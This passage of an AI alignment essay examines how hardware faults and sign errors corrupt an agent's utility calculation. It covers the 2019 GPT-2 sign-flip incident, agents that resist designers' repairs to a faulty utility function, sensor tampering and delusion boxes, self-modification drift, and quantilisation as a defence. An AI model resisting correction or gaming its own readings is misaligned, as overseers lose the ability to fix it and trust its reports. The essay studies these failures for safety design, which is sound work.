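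That core had a fixed, input-dependent error that nobody had designed or searched for. It returned values that were too low for the two inputs above, so a maximiser of positive scores would have passed over them. For some other inputs it returned values that were too high, such as 32,809 instead of 26,854 for 1.1¹⁰⁷, and a maximiser could have chosen one of those. But that result is only 22% too high, and for W the fault must return a value far above every correct one. The agent must also be able to bring W about, because it evaluates the results of its plans, not arbitrary strings of bits.

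Another commenter blamed the design. He distinguished the utility function in the specification, the function that the hardware computes, and the function that the designers pass to the search. He asked why designers who want the agent to maximise the specified function would pass the computed one to the search. Chantiel agreed that this was a flaw but knew of no planning method without it. A search can only get the utility of a world if some machine calculates it, and that machine can fail. Letting the agent choose a more reliable function for itself would not help, because it would have to score the candidates on the same faulty hardware.

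The same commenter thought that hardware faults would cause very few AI failures compared with bad designs and mistakes in coding or training. Chantiel accepted this for ordinary programs, which come across a fault-triggering input only by bad luck. But a maximiser acts on the highest score it finds, so one such input among billions is enough to decide what it does. (An agent that knew about the danger might take precautions before it found W. Whether it would want to is a question for the next section.)

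### A reversed sign

A lasting fault can also affect every score at once. Computers usually store a number's sign in a single bit. If that bit flips in a weight that multiplies the whole utility function, the agent computes −U instead of U. The plan with the highest −U is the plan with the lowest U:

argmax (−U) = argmin U

In the greenhouse, the four plans now score −82, −78, −60 and −9, so the program opens the vents. It still forecasts as accurately and carries out the plan as competently as before, but it now uses those abilities to find the worst result by the gardener's standard.

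If an agent reverses the sign of its utilities, searching through more plans makes the result worse. When utilities are normally distributed, the worst plan on a list is typically as far below the average as the best is above it. Compared with choosing the best plan, the agent therefore loses twice as much as one that picks at random. Its loss is 5.0 standard deviations for a list of 100 plans and 9.7 for a list of a million. The reversal does even more harm if the worst possibilities are much further from the average than the best ones.

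An agent that maximises the expected value of −U still satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so its preferences do not reveal the fault.

Most other lasting faults are less harmful. If a fault scrambles the weights of the twenty beds, the program will favour some beds over others for no good reason, but it won't systematically look for plans that kill the plants. An agent gets the worst outcome by the standard of U only if it represents U accurately and an error reverses that representation.

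### A harmless worst outcome

*Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, discusses how to limit this damage. It uses V for a function that represents human values exactly. An AI system that maximises V is only a small change away from one that maximises −V, and the worst outcome by human standards may be much worse than everyone's death. The article calls the danger of such an outcome a hyperexistential risk.

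One apparent fix is to give the system the utility function

U = V + W

where W is now a second utility function and not Chantiel's world. W ranks some harmless thing as the worst possible. In Arbital's example, it is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code written on it. If a cosmic ray then flips the sign of U, the system fills the universe with these pieces of paper. Everyone still dies, but nobody suffers a fate worse than death.

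This works only if making the papers uses resources that the system could otherwise spend on changing V. If one sheet were enough to make W as bad as possible, the reversed system would write one sheet and then use the rest of its resources to minimise V. Suppose instead that each 1% of its resources can either change V by 1 point, up or down, or produce enough paper to lower W by 10 points. The reversed system then gains 10 points for every 1% it spends on paper and only 1 point for every 1% it spends on making people miserable, so it spends everything on paper.

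But the proposal protects only against a sign error in U as a whole. Here is what the system does if the error is in one of the parts:

| Where the sign error is | The system maximises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | V + W | V as high as possible, no papers |
| The whole of U | −V − W | Papers everywhere |
| V only | −V + W | V as low as possible, no papers |
| W only | V − W | Papers everywhere |

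If the error is in V alone, the system avoids the papers and makes everything else as bad as it can, which W was meant to prevent. The last row shows a failure that adding W introduces, because without W the system would have no term that could make it fill the universe with paper.

Arbital rejects the proposal for another reason. Papers like these would never matter to anyone if U didn't refer to them, and a system that understood this would have a motive to leave W out of its successor. W could instead refer to something that nobody cares about but that still happens occasionally, which would give the system an ordinary reason to keep preventing it. The designers would then have to keep W's weight low enough that the system didn't neglect V to prevent this event.

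Arbital's preferred solution is not to give an early system a full description of human values, especially of anything people consider worse than death. If its training data label death and every worse fate simply as "bad", a sign error is much less likely to lead it to the worst of them. A commenter on the article doubted that this is feasible, because a system has to compare being free of pain with being in pain to learn how much people value the former. Another pointed out the drawback that such a system would be indifferent between two terrible outcomes.

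Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, suggested multiplying instead of adding. Let U lie between 0 and 1, and let X be some trivial feature of the world that the agent can easily set to 1 or −1, such as the position of a switch. The agent maximises

X · U

Normally the maximiser sets X to 1 and makes U as high as possible. If the sign of the product or of U alone flips, it sets X to −1 and still makes U as high as possible, so this design still works after an error that makes V + W fail.

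Armstrong's agent has a weakness that an ordinary maximiser doesn't. If a fault subtracts 1 from every value of U, the best world scores 0 and the worst scores −1. An ordinary maximiser would make the same choices as before, but Armstrong's agent would set X to −1 and bring about the worst world, because (−1) × (−1) = 1 is the highest product available. Multiplying by X also can't correct a sign error in one part of U, such as the part that counts suffering.

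### A sign error in training

Something close to the third row of the table happened at OpenAI in 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al.) describes training the language model GPT-2 to write text that people would rate highly. The model's reward was the predicted rating of its text minus a penalty for straying too far from its original way of writing. The penalty kept the text natural.

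A bug introduced during a reorganisation of the code flipped the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural English while optimising for the lowest possible ratings. The researchers had told their human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The training ran overnight while the researchers were asleep, and they discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

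The accident shows that a reversed sign can leave a system competent, as the argument about −U implies. The penalty plays a role like W's. The result was worse by the raters' standard because their ratings were reversed while the penalty still worked. However, a programmer's mistake caused the accident, not a flipped bit in a chip. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any human rater halt the training, much as Toyota workers can pull a cord to stop a production line.

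### How often chips miscalculate

Engineers call it silent data corruption when hardware returns a wrong result without warning. Meta (2025) explains that such errors can go unnoticed for a long time unless the results are far off. Companies look for faulty chips by running calculations with known answers.

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines in Google's data centres. Dixit and colleagues (2021) found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines in Facebook's. Both estimates are very roughly one machine in a thousand. Earlier studies had mostly looked at errors from radiation, but these faults came from defects in the chips and often recurred.

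Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, reported that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's machines cause silent corruption. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms, with no clear improvement in the newer ones. Mitra and colleagues regard these numbers as lower limits because their tests can't find every bad chip. For one widely used type of server, tests before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines.

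Known bad processors gave a median of 820,000 wrong results per billion hours of testing, or about one every 51 days. For defective chips that train AI systems, the median was about one every 45 days. Averaged over all processors, the bad processors' errors come to about one per processor every 140 years. Hardly any real chip errs at that rate, because about 999 in 1,000 have no known defect of this kind and the remaining one errs several times a year. The result of a calculation on a bad chip can also depend on the chip's temperature and voltage, so it may be right one day and wrong the next, which makes these errors neither strictly fixed nor strictly transient.

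Large training runs use so many chips that they meet these errors regularly. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of silent corruption every week or two during the training of Google's Gemini. It also reports that silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in the training of Meta's Llama 3, which used up to 16,000 GPUs. The figures from Mitra and colleagues suggest that about 16 of 16,000 chips would be bad, and if each erred every 45 days, there would be an error roughly every three days. Engineers at Meta were still studying silent corruption in a large fleet in 2026 (Deutsch, Dixit and colleagues, *PinDrop*, 2026).

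A greenhouse program that compares four plans a night could run on a sound chip for many lifetimes without such an error. Even on a bad chip, a program that scores a million plans a second would score about 4 trillion between errors. Many of those errors would occur outside the utility calculation or change a score only slightly.

### What the wrong numbers look like

How much harm a fault does to a maximiser depends on the number the fault produces. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, in enough detail to follow each signal through the circuits. They ran 63 small test programs and recorded 25,000 cases of silent corruption and 28,000 in which the program hung or the chip detected an error it couldn't correct. Nearly half of the faults that had any effect in this simulation gave no warning, whereas one of Chantiel's critics had expected a natural hardware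 fault to crash the system or break something unimportant.

The silent faults corrupted about 600 million numbers:

| Corrupted result | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.7% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.3% |
| Plus infinity | 0.5% |
| "Not a number" | 0.4% |
| Minus infinity | 0.1% |

The zeros would do little harm to the greenhouse program. Its scores run from 0 to 100, so a false zero only removes a plan from consideration. But suppose the gardener had told it to count the points each plan loses, as negative numbers. Heating all night would then score −18 and opening the vents −91, and a false zero would look like a perfect result. Subtracting 100 from every utility makes no difference to a maximiser that computes its utilities correctly, but on faulty hardware it can turn the most common error from almost harmless to disastrous.

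Plus infinity is higher than every real score, but only one corruption in 200 took that form. Computers use the code "not a number" for the result of an impossible calculation, such as zero divided by zero. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, a greater-than test involving this code is always false. A plan with this score is therefore never replaced if it comes first on the list, and is passed over if it comes later. A simple check would catch these special values, but they make up only 1% of the corruptions.

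When a fault turned one ordinary number into another, it changed more than one bit in over 60% of cases. The bits that matter most to a number's size changed least often, so a jump from 9 to over a million is not a typical hardware error. The simulation doesn't show how often such faults occur in practice, because the researchers inserted the defects themselves.

### Voting

Engineers can reduce errors by running the same calculation three times and taking a majority vote. If each run is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then the majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are:

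3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.001, this comes to 0.000003. One error in a thousand becomes about one in 330,000.

The calculation also applies to the choice of chips. If one chip in a thousand is bad and we pick three at random, the chance of getting at least two bad ones is about 0.000003. Even then, the vote would go wrong only if both failed on the same operation. Running the program three times on the same bad chip gives much less protection, since the Facebook core that returned 0 for 1.1⁵³ would have returned 0 all three times.

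Utilities are numbers, so two faulty runs may give two different wrong answers and leave no majority. The agent can instead take the median of the three scores. If the scores for opening the vents are 9, 9 and 1,048,585, the median is 9. The median is far too high only if at least two of the three scores are.

Voting triples the amount of computing. Running everything twice doubles it, and only detects errors without correcting them. Mitra and colleagues consider the extra energy, time and chip area too much for ordinary data-centre hardware. Many chips instead protect their memory with error-correcting codes, which store a few extra bits that the chip can use to repair a damaged number. But *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that these codes don't eliminate silent errors, even when combined with safety margins and repeated execution.

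### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The vote is itself a calculation, and the part that counts the votes can fail. John von Neumann, who had helped to found expected-utility theory, studied this problem in a 1956 paper, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. Suppose each of three inputs is wrong with probability η (eta), and the part that takes the vote returns the opposite of the majority with probability ε. The result is then wrong with probability

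ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If η and ε are both 0.001, this is 0.001003. The vote removes nearly all the input errors, but the part that takes the vote adds its own. A machine whose answer comes from a single part can't be more reliable than that part.

Von Neumann avoided relying on any single part by replacing each wire with a large bundle of wires that all carry the same signal. He counted the signal as "on" if nearly all the wires were on and "off" if nearly all were off. After each step of the calculation, many voting parts each take three wires from the bundle, more or less at random, and pass on the majority signal. The voting stops errors from building up from one step to the next, and mixing the wires keeps the errors roughly independent.

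Suppose a bundle has 1,000 wires, each wrong with probability 0.001. On average one wire is wrong, and the chance that 20 or more are wrong is less than one in 10¹⁸. An engineer can bring the chance of a misread signal as close to zero as desired by using larger bundles, even though every part remains unreliable. This works only if the parts are reliable enough. With votes among three wires, the method fails if ε is 1/6 or more, because repeated voting then drives each wire's chance of being wrong towards 1/2.

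Von Neumann's method needed a very large number of parts. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes and parts that failed 0.5% of the time. He calculated that each wire would have to become a bundle of about 14,000 wires for the computer to run for eight hours between errors. Modern chips fail far less often, so engineers need much less duplication.

All these results depend on the failures being independent. Suppose each of three runs still fails with probability 0.001, but a tenth of the failures affect all three runs in the same way. The majority is then wrong with probability

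0.0001 + 3 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001

That is about 34 times as often as with independent failures. Adding more runs hardly helps, because the shared failures cause almost all the remaining errors.

A shared design flaw is the extreme case. If all three chips store totals as 16-bit integers, the same totals wrap round on all of them, and the vote is unanimous for the wrong answer. The vote also fails in Chantiel's world if W triggers the same fault in every copy. Engineers can make this less likely by using chips of different designs, or by compiling the program in different ways so that each copy stores the description of W differently. Neither precaution would have caught the bug at OpenAI, because the reversed sign was in the program itself. Three computers running that program correctly would all have trained the model to write the text that people rated lowest.

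## Would the agent detect and repair its own errors?

A maximiser has a reason to prevent faults in its utility calculation, and it will want to repair some of the faults it already has. But it has to judge each repair with the same faulty calculation, so it may reject a repair it needs. It may also find an input that triggers a fault before it has repaired that fault. If it also makes small mistakes in choosing how to modify itself, the damage can grow over time.

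### Why a maximiser protects its utility function

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that is offered a new utility function that values checkers as well. The robot evaluates the offer with its current function, which counts only chess. It would play less chess with the new function, so it resists the change. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made the general argument earlier in *The basic AI drives* (2008), which claimed that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their utility measurement systems from corruption.

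A change to an agent's utility function matters a great deal because it affects every later choice. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them, and it then works against what it used to want. In a machine, such a mutation would be a hardware fault, so by the same argument the agent has reason to guard against faults as well as meddling.

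Omohundro lists three exceptions. An agent whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function equals zero should overwrite that function with zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function it never expects to use. An agent under threat might make itself want revenge even when revenge would leave it worse off, so that its enemies believe it will retaliate. The 2013 paper adds bargains, such as one in which a very poor system accepts payment to promote a marketer's products. Of these, deletion is the most likely to cause an evaluation error. If the greenhouse program deletes the rule for scoring a bed that is currently empty and the gardener later plants something there, the program's scores will be wrong.

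*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the argument that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent at no point acts irrationally by abandoning a goal, because once it has done so, it no longer has that goal to pursue. This may be right about what rationality forbids, but it makes little difference to what a maximiser does. A maximiser still has the goal when it decides whether to abandon it, and abandoning a goal usually scores badly by that goal's own standard.

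### When the argument holds

Hibbard (2012) turned the argument into a proof in *Model-based Utility Functions*. At each step, his agent chooses an action together with the program that will make its next choice, and it scores each pair with its present utility function. Hibbard proved that the agent always keeps its present program if the discount factor is constant, the environment cannot read or alter the program, and the agent switches programs only for a strict improvement. The assumption about the environment excludes cosmic rays and any other outside cause of changes to the program.

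Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the result depends on how the agent scores the future. To see why, suppose the greenhouse program can replace the gardener's rule with one that gives every outcome full marks. It has the same four plans every night, with true utilities of 0.82, 0.78, 0.60 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its discount factor γ is 0.99. With the new rule, every plan would score the same, so it would pick one at random and get 0.57 a night on average. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

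| Agent | Scores later nights with | Expects later choices to follow | Keeping the rule scores | Replacing it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The rule it will have then | Either policy | 82 | 100 |
| Ignorant | The rule it has now | Its present policy | 82 | 82 |
| Realistic | The rule it has now | The policy it will have then | 82 | 57.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces the rule. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that the new rule would change its behaviour, so it is indifferent and might replace the rule by accident. Only the realistic agent reliably keeps the original rule. An agent therefore preserves its goals if it foresees how a change will affect its later choices and judges the results by its current utility function.

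The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the realistic agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a successor that would choose badly after some possible observation. Keeping the present policy does at least as well after every observation and better after that one, so it has a higher expected utility. The agent therefore rejects the successor, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. It may still adopt harmless changes, such as faster code that makes equally good choices. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, whereas Hibbard had proved only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is true even of ignorant agents.

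Everitt and colleagues also count accidents as self-modification, such as a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its computer. In the greenhouse, heating all night might overheat the chip and make the program's choices random from then on. The realistic program would predict this and stop heating at 3 a.m. A steady 0.78 a night is worth 78, while one night at 0.82 followed by random choices is worth 57.5. The ignorant program would heat all night and ruin its chip.

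### Does the agent protect U or Û?

The theorem assumes that the agent computes its utility function U correctly. A real machine chooses according to the utilities it computes, Û, so it protects Û. This prevents future errors if Û equals U today, but if Û is already wrong, the agent may protect the error.

Suppose the gardener lets the greenhouse program that skips bed 7 decide whether to adopt a corrected version. The corrected version would divert some heat to that bed. The other nineteen beds would together earn 76 points a night instead of 77, while bed 7 would earn 4 instead of 0. The true total would rise from 77 to 80. But the faulty program doesn't count bed 7, so it calculates a fall from 77 to 76 and rejects the correction.

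Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will likewise resist its designers if they try to correct a wrongly specified utility function. They describe a similar problem with agents that learn what to value. If learning changes the function the agent uses to judge the future, a realistic agent has an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, and might disable the process that would have corrected its scores.

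### Nesov's argument that the agent would want the repair

The bug with bed 7 affects many outcomes, including those that follow the repair. LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov argued that the agent in Chantiel's example is different because its evaluator is wrong only about the world W, which it scores at 999999999.

Nesov compared two worlds. In X the agent keeps the faulty evaluator, and in Y it has a sound one. Neither is W, so Û(X) = U(X) and Û(Y) = U(Y). U(Y) is higher than U(X), because in X the agent might come across W and ruin the world to bring it about. Û(Y) is therefore also higher than Û(X), so the agent wants the repair.

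Chantiel first replied that the agent would prefer X, because with a sound evaluator it would no longer pursue W and would lose that enormous score. Nesov objected that comparing X with Y involves only their own scores, not W's. Chantiel then agreed that the agent would want the repair if it hadn't yet found W. But he argued that once the agent has evaluated W, it is too late, because the agent will pursue the highest score it has seen.

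We can see what changes by calculating the expected utilities. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 0.9 if nothing goes wrong. It believes that keeping its evaluator carries a 1% chance that a fault will lead it to create a worthless world, and that a repair would cost 0.001. Before it finds W, it can describe the danger only in general terms, as "a world I chose because of a fault". This description doesn't trigger the fault, so it correctly scores 0:

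EU(keep) = 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.891

EU(repair) = 0.9 − 0.001 = 0.899

The agent chooses the repair. Now suppose it finds the full description of W and uses it in place of the general one:

EU(keep) = 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 999,999,999 ≈ 10,000,000

The agent still thinks keeping the evaluator has a 1% chance of leading to that world, but it now wants to keep the evaluator. So Nesov's argument works only while the agent thinks about X in general terms. If the agent predicts in full detail where keeping the evaluator would lead, it might predict W itself.

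Chantiel wondered whether this contradicts the claim that agents preserve their utility functions, since here an agent wants to change its own. Nesov replied that damage can make it unclear which part of a system describes its goals. A repair could restore a part that clearly describes goals, but they might not be the ones the system had before the damage. Chantiel's example doesn't contradict the claim, though, because the agent judges the repair by its current scores, as Omohundro argued agents will, and those scores favour the repair until the agent finds W.

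### What a repair requires

To repair an error, the agent has to notice it, score the repair correctly, and finish before it has acted on the error. Different errors fail different parts of this test:

| Error | How the agent could notice it | Does it score the repair correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Small transient noise | Evaluate the same plan twice | Usually, if it averages many evaluations |
| Bed 7 missing | Compare its program with the gardener's note | No, the repair lowers the score |
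| Every sign reversed | Compare its scores with the note | No, a successful repair looks like a disaster |
| Every outcome scores 100 | Compare the scores of different outcomes | No, repairing and not repairing tie |
| False score for W, not yet found | Test the chip | Yes |
| False score for W, already found | Test the chip | No |

An agent can notice an error without having any reason to correct it. The program with the reversed sign may notice that its scores contradict the gardener's note. But a repair would lead it to save the plants, which it now scores as the worst result, so it will try to prevent the repair. The program that gives every outcome 100 has no reason to resist a repair or to accept one. Before that fault occurred, a realistic program would have tried to prevent it.

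Noise can also make the agent decide wrongly about a repair, though this problem is less severe. Suppose a repair would raise the discounted total by 0.5, but each evaluation of a total has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. An agent that evaluates each option once rejects the repair 36% of the time, but averaging 100 evaluations of each option reduces this to about 0.02%.

Nesov thought that the agent would probably have plenty of time. Even a damaged AI system has an incentive to fix its own bugs, and it could proofread, test and formally verify its code, and add redundancy against hardware failures. Chantiel agreed that it could do all this, but only if it thought of the danger and acted before its search found W. The agent's preference for avoiding W need not influence the search, which looks for worlds with high scores and may never evaluate whether searching in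 a particular direction is a good idea.

Chantiel also argued that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that the agent will repair the fault before finding W, because a more powerful agent would find W sooner too. Suppose the agent takes a day to notice and repair the fault, and meanwhile tries a billion random descriptions of worlds a second. If the fault depends on 40 particular bits, the search will almost certainly find W first. With 47 bits the chance is about 46%, and with 64 it is about one in 200,000. Making the agent a thousand times faster at everything doesn't change these odds.

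An agent may find an input that triggers an error in its utility function before it thinks to repair the error. A person would think of hardware bugs in general long before finding a specific description that triggers one. Chantiel suggested that an AI system might be better at narrow technical problems, such as finding an input that makes a function return 999999999, than at planning its own maintenance. If it searches an enormous number of possible worlds before taking its first action, it may have no chance to repair anything.

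### Readings and outcomes

An agent could also reject a repair because it likes the errors. *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, an essay on LessWrong, explains how designers might build such an agent by mistake. They give it a function, CalculateUtility, that works out how good the world is from the agent's current beliefs. They could then have the agent choose the action after which it expects CalculateUtility to return the highest value, or have it predict the results of each action and run CalculateUtility on those predictions now.

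To adapt the essay's example to the greenhouse, suppose the program can turn off the heating and put a warm lamp next to each thermometer. It predicts that it would then believe the beds were warm and score them at 95, although their true score would be 20. Heating all night would give a true score of 82. An agent that maximises its future readings chooses the lamps, because 95 is more than 82, while an agent that scores the outcomes it predicts chooses the heating, because 82 is more than 20.

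Some commenters doubted that an agent could consider the lamps. One pointed out that many AI programs represent a belief just by storing a statement, so they can't distinguish between what is true and what they believe. He argued that such a program would have to conclude that the lamps lead to both 20 and 95. Another replied that the program only has to conclude that the lamps lead to 20 and that it will later believe they led to 95. This requires the program to keep track of who believes what, including what its future self will believe.

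Omohundro makes the same distinction with a chess robot that stores the number of games it has won. If its utility depends on the stored number, the robot can increase that number directly without playing chess. If its utility instead depends on winning games, changing the number doesn't increase its utility.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied an extreme case in which an agent has a "delusion box" that lets it replace its observations with anything it chooses. If the agent's utility is a reward that arrives with its observations, the box can provide the maximum reward at every step. Ring and Orseau argued that such an agent will use the box once it is confident that the box works.

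Hibbard proposed that the agent should instead calculate utility from a model of the environment that it has learned. In one of his examples, the agent earns 1 point whenever its action matches the next value of a variable in the environment. By watching the variable, it can predict three values out of four, and it guesses the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points. If it used the box, it would have to guess every value and would average 0.5, so it avoids the box. Hibbard showed this with examples rather than a general proof. He also noted that once an agent has an accurate model of a fully predictable environment, it no longer needs to observe that environment, so it no longer has this reason to avoid the box.

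Reward maximisers and hedonistic agents therefore pursue high readings, whereas Hibbard's agents pursue outcomes. Realistic agents can pursue either, depending on what their utility function refers to. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent whose utility is the reward it receives. If the agent is realistic, it won't rewrite its utility function to always return 1, because its future self would then stop trying to win. But their theorem doesn't rule out the agent hacking the chess program to get a high reward without winning.

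Chantiel's agent pursues outcomes. It runs its evaluator on predicted worlds and gives no weight to what the evaluator will return later, yet it still pursues W. Designing an agent this way removes its incentive to tamper with its readings, but leaves it just as vulnerable to errors in the evaluator it already uses.

### How small errors can grow through self-modification

So far, the agent has always chosen the modification with the highest expected utility by its current scores. Tětek and colleagues considered an ε-optimiser, which may instead choose one up to ε worse than the best available.

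Suppose a bad modification causes a loss of δ (delta), counted from step t onwards. When the agent makes its first choice, it discounts that loss to γ^(t−1) · δ. An ε-optimiser can accept a discounted loss of up to ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). It also can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is the most the agent could get from that point on. Theorem 7 in the paper therefore limits the expected loss at step t to

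min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit grows tenfold about every 229 steps and reaches the maximum of 100 after about 920. A perfect maximiser whose utilities have a fixed error of up to 0.01 a step behaves differently:

| Step | Maximum expected loss for a self-modifying ε-optimiser | Maximum loss for a perfect maximiser with a fixed utility error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
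| 230 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 459 | 1 | 2 |
| 688 | 10 | 2 |
| 917 | 100 | 2 |

(The two errors are not directly comparable. In the second column ε is an error in the discounted total, and in the third it is an error in the utility of a single step.)

The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose the program gets 1 point for each night the greenhouse plants survive. It keeps them alive for 917 nights, then hands over to a successor that lets them freeze. The successor's failure will eventually lose 100 points, but discounted to the first night, that loss counts for less than 0.01. So the program can choose this plan and still be an ε-optimiser. If it couldn't modify itself and had to choose within 0.01 of the best option every night, it would refuse to let the plants freeze when that night came.

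Theorem 7 limits only the average loss, so a rare event can also cause a large loss early on. If some event has a one in 10,000 chance of happening on the first night, the agent can choose a successor that would be useless after that event. The agent would lose 99 points if the event happened, but its average loss would be only 0.0099 points.

The perfect maximiser's loss doesn't grow, because the maximiser and every successor it chooses always take the best action according to Û, a definite but wrong utility function. Theorem 9 gives a maximum loss of 2, which is the same at every step.

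Tětek and colleagues don't discuss hardware faults, so putting transient errors in the first class and fixed errors in the second is an inference. An agent with transient errors doesn't consistently maximise any one function and can make small mistakes in choosing a successor, whereas an agent with fixed errors in its outcome utilities consistently maximises Û. The random errors in their Theorem 10 count as fixed, because the error for each history stays the same on re-evaluation. But some fixed errors belong in the first class. For example, the machine that loses 0.1 points for every term it adds doesn't maximise the expected value of any function of outcomes.

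Noise makes this kind of decline possible, but not inevitable. Suppose the program compares a sound successor, worth 100, with one that will fail after 917 nights, worth 99.99. If each score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.01, the program picks the bad successor 24% of the time. But if the successor can still evaluate and replace itself, it gets another chance to correct the mistake every night. After 230 nights the difference has grown from 0.01 to 0.1, and a new comparison would almost certainly detect it. In the paper's worst-case example, each policy hands over to the next without this check. The decline is most dangerous when a modification damages the agent's ability or motive to reconsider that modification.

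An agent that knew about its own errors might be more reluctant to modify itself. Tětek and colleagues leave this question open and note that such knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

### Limits of the model

Theorem 7 is a worst-case result, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do this badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, that nobody corrects it from outside, and that no error exceeds ε. The last assumption excludes gross faults like the one at W.

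The growth in the loss comes entirely from discounting. If the agent cares less about later steps, by its own standard it has lost at most 0.01. The result is worrying only if the agent's designers care about the distant future and added discounting for convenience, such as to make the calculation manageable. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With ε still at 0.01, the limit reaches its maximum after about 67 steps if γ is 0.9 and after about 11,500 if γ is 0.999.

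This model, like the one Everitt and colleagues use, treats the agent as separate from its environment, so the agent changes only when it chooses a new policy. In a real machine, a cosmic ray or a worn-out chip could change the utility calculation without any choice by the agent. Hibbard closes his paper by similarly warning that a physical agent may make mistakes or fail to prevent others from corrupting it.

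## How should an agent with an unreliable utility calculation be built?

Since a faulty agent may reject the repair it needs, its designers have to allow for faults before they switch it on. They can have it pick at random among the better options instead of always taking the highest score. They can give it a utility function that does little harm when miscalculated. Or they can have it compare only a few plans that it has good reason to consider. Most of these precautions lose some utility when the calculation is right, so how much precaution is worthwhile depends on how common the faults are and how much damage they do.

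### Picking at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation in a 2016 paper. The agent starts from a probability distribution D over options that its designers trust. In the greenhouse, D might consist of the plans that gardeners have used on cold nights, weighted by how often they used each one. A q-quantiliser ranks these plans by computed utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, with probabilities proportional to those in D. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The agent imitates the gardeners when q is 1 and comes closer to maximising over the plans they might use as q shrinks towards 0.

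The rule can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as D does. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result with a short proof. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under D, and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser.

- If a is inside the top fraction, Q(a) = D(a)/q, because the plans there have a total probability of q under D and the agent scales them up to 1.
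- If a is below the top fraction, Q(a) = 0.
- If a lies on the boundary, the agent counts only part of its probability, so Q(a) is at most D(a)/q.

Adding these up over any set B of bad plans gives

Q(B) ≤ D(B)/q

Suppose one plan in a million under D triggers a fault and gets an enormous score. A maximiser that draws ten million plans from D will find about ten of these. It is almost certain to act on a fault, since the chance that it finds none is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.00005. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 that scored the same plans would keep the best 100,000, including the ten faulty ones, and pick one at random, so it would act on a fault only about once in 10,000 choices.

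To see what the quantiliser gives up, suppose that the true utilities of ordinary plans have a standard normal distribution and that a fault-triggering plan is truly worth −1,000:

| Rule | Chance of acting on a fault | Average utility without faults | Average utility with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate (q = 1) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| q = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.75 | 1.74 |
| q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 2.56 |
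| q = 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | 2.36 |
| q = 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 3.96 | −6.08 |
| Maximise over ten million plans | 99.995% | 5.3 | about −1,000 |

A designer who knew all these numbers would choose a q somewhat below 0.01. In practice she is unlikely to know how common the faults are or how much harm they do. Demski and Garrabrant complain that lowering q will seem to improve performance while raising the risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the table, an agent with q = 0.0001 would do better than the others about 99 times out of 100.

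A maximiser that draws only 100 plans from D also acts on a fault about once in 10,000 choices, but its average utility without faults is 2.51 rather than 2.67. Taylor proved that no rule can beat the quantiliser under the same cap, which lets an agent make each plan at most 1/q times as likely as under D. The quantiliser does best because it gives the plans with the highest scores as much probability as the cap allows. If a rule exceeds the cap for even one plan, all the hidden harm might lie in that plan.

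The designers could also have the agent discard any plan whose score is impossibly high and then quantilise over the rest. This would remove a greenhouse plan that scores 1,048,585 out of 100, but not a faulty plan that scores 99.

### What the designers need to know about the errors

The cap limits how often the agent picks a bad plan, but the designers may also want a guarantee about average utility. Carey compared the guarantees that different rules can give. He assumed that the designers know only that scores under D are at most k too high on average, and he then considered how far individual scores might be off:

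| Possible errors in individual scores | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| At most c too high, but perhaps far too low | Maximise or imitate, depending on c and k |
| Perhaps far too high, but never too low | Quantilise |
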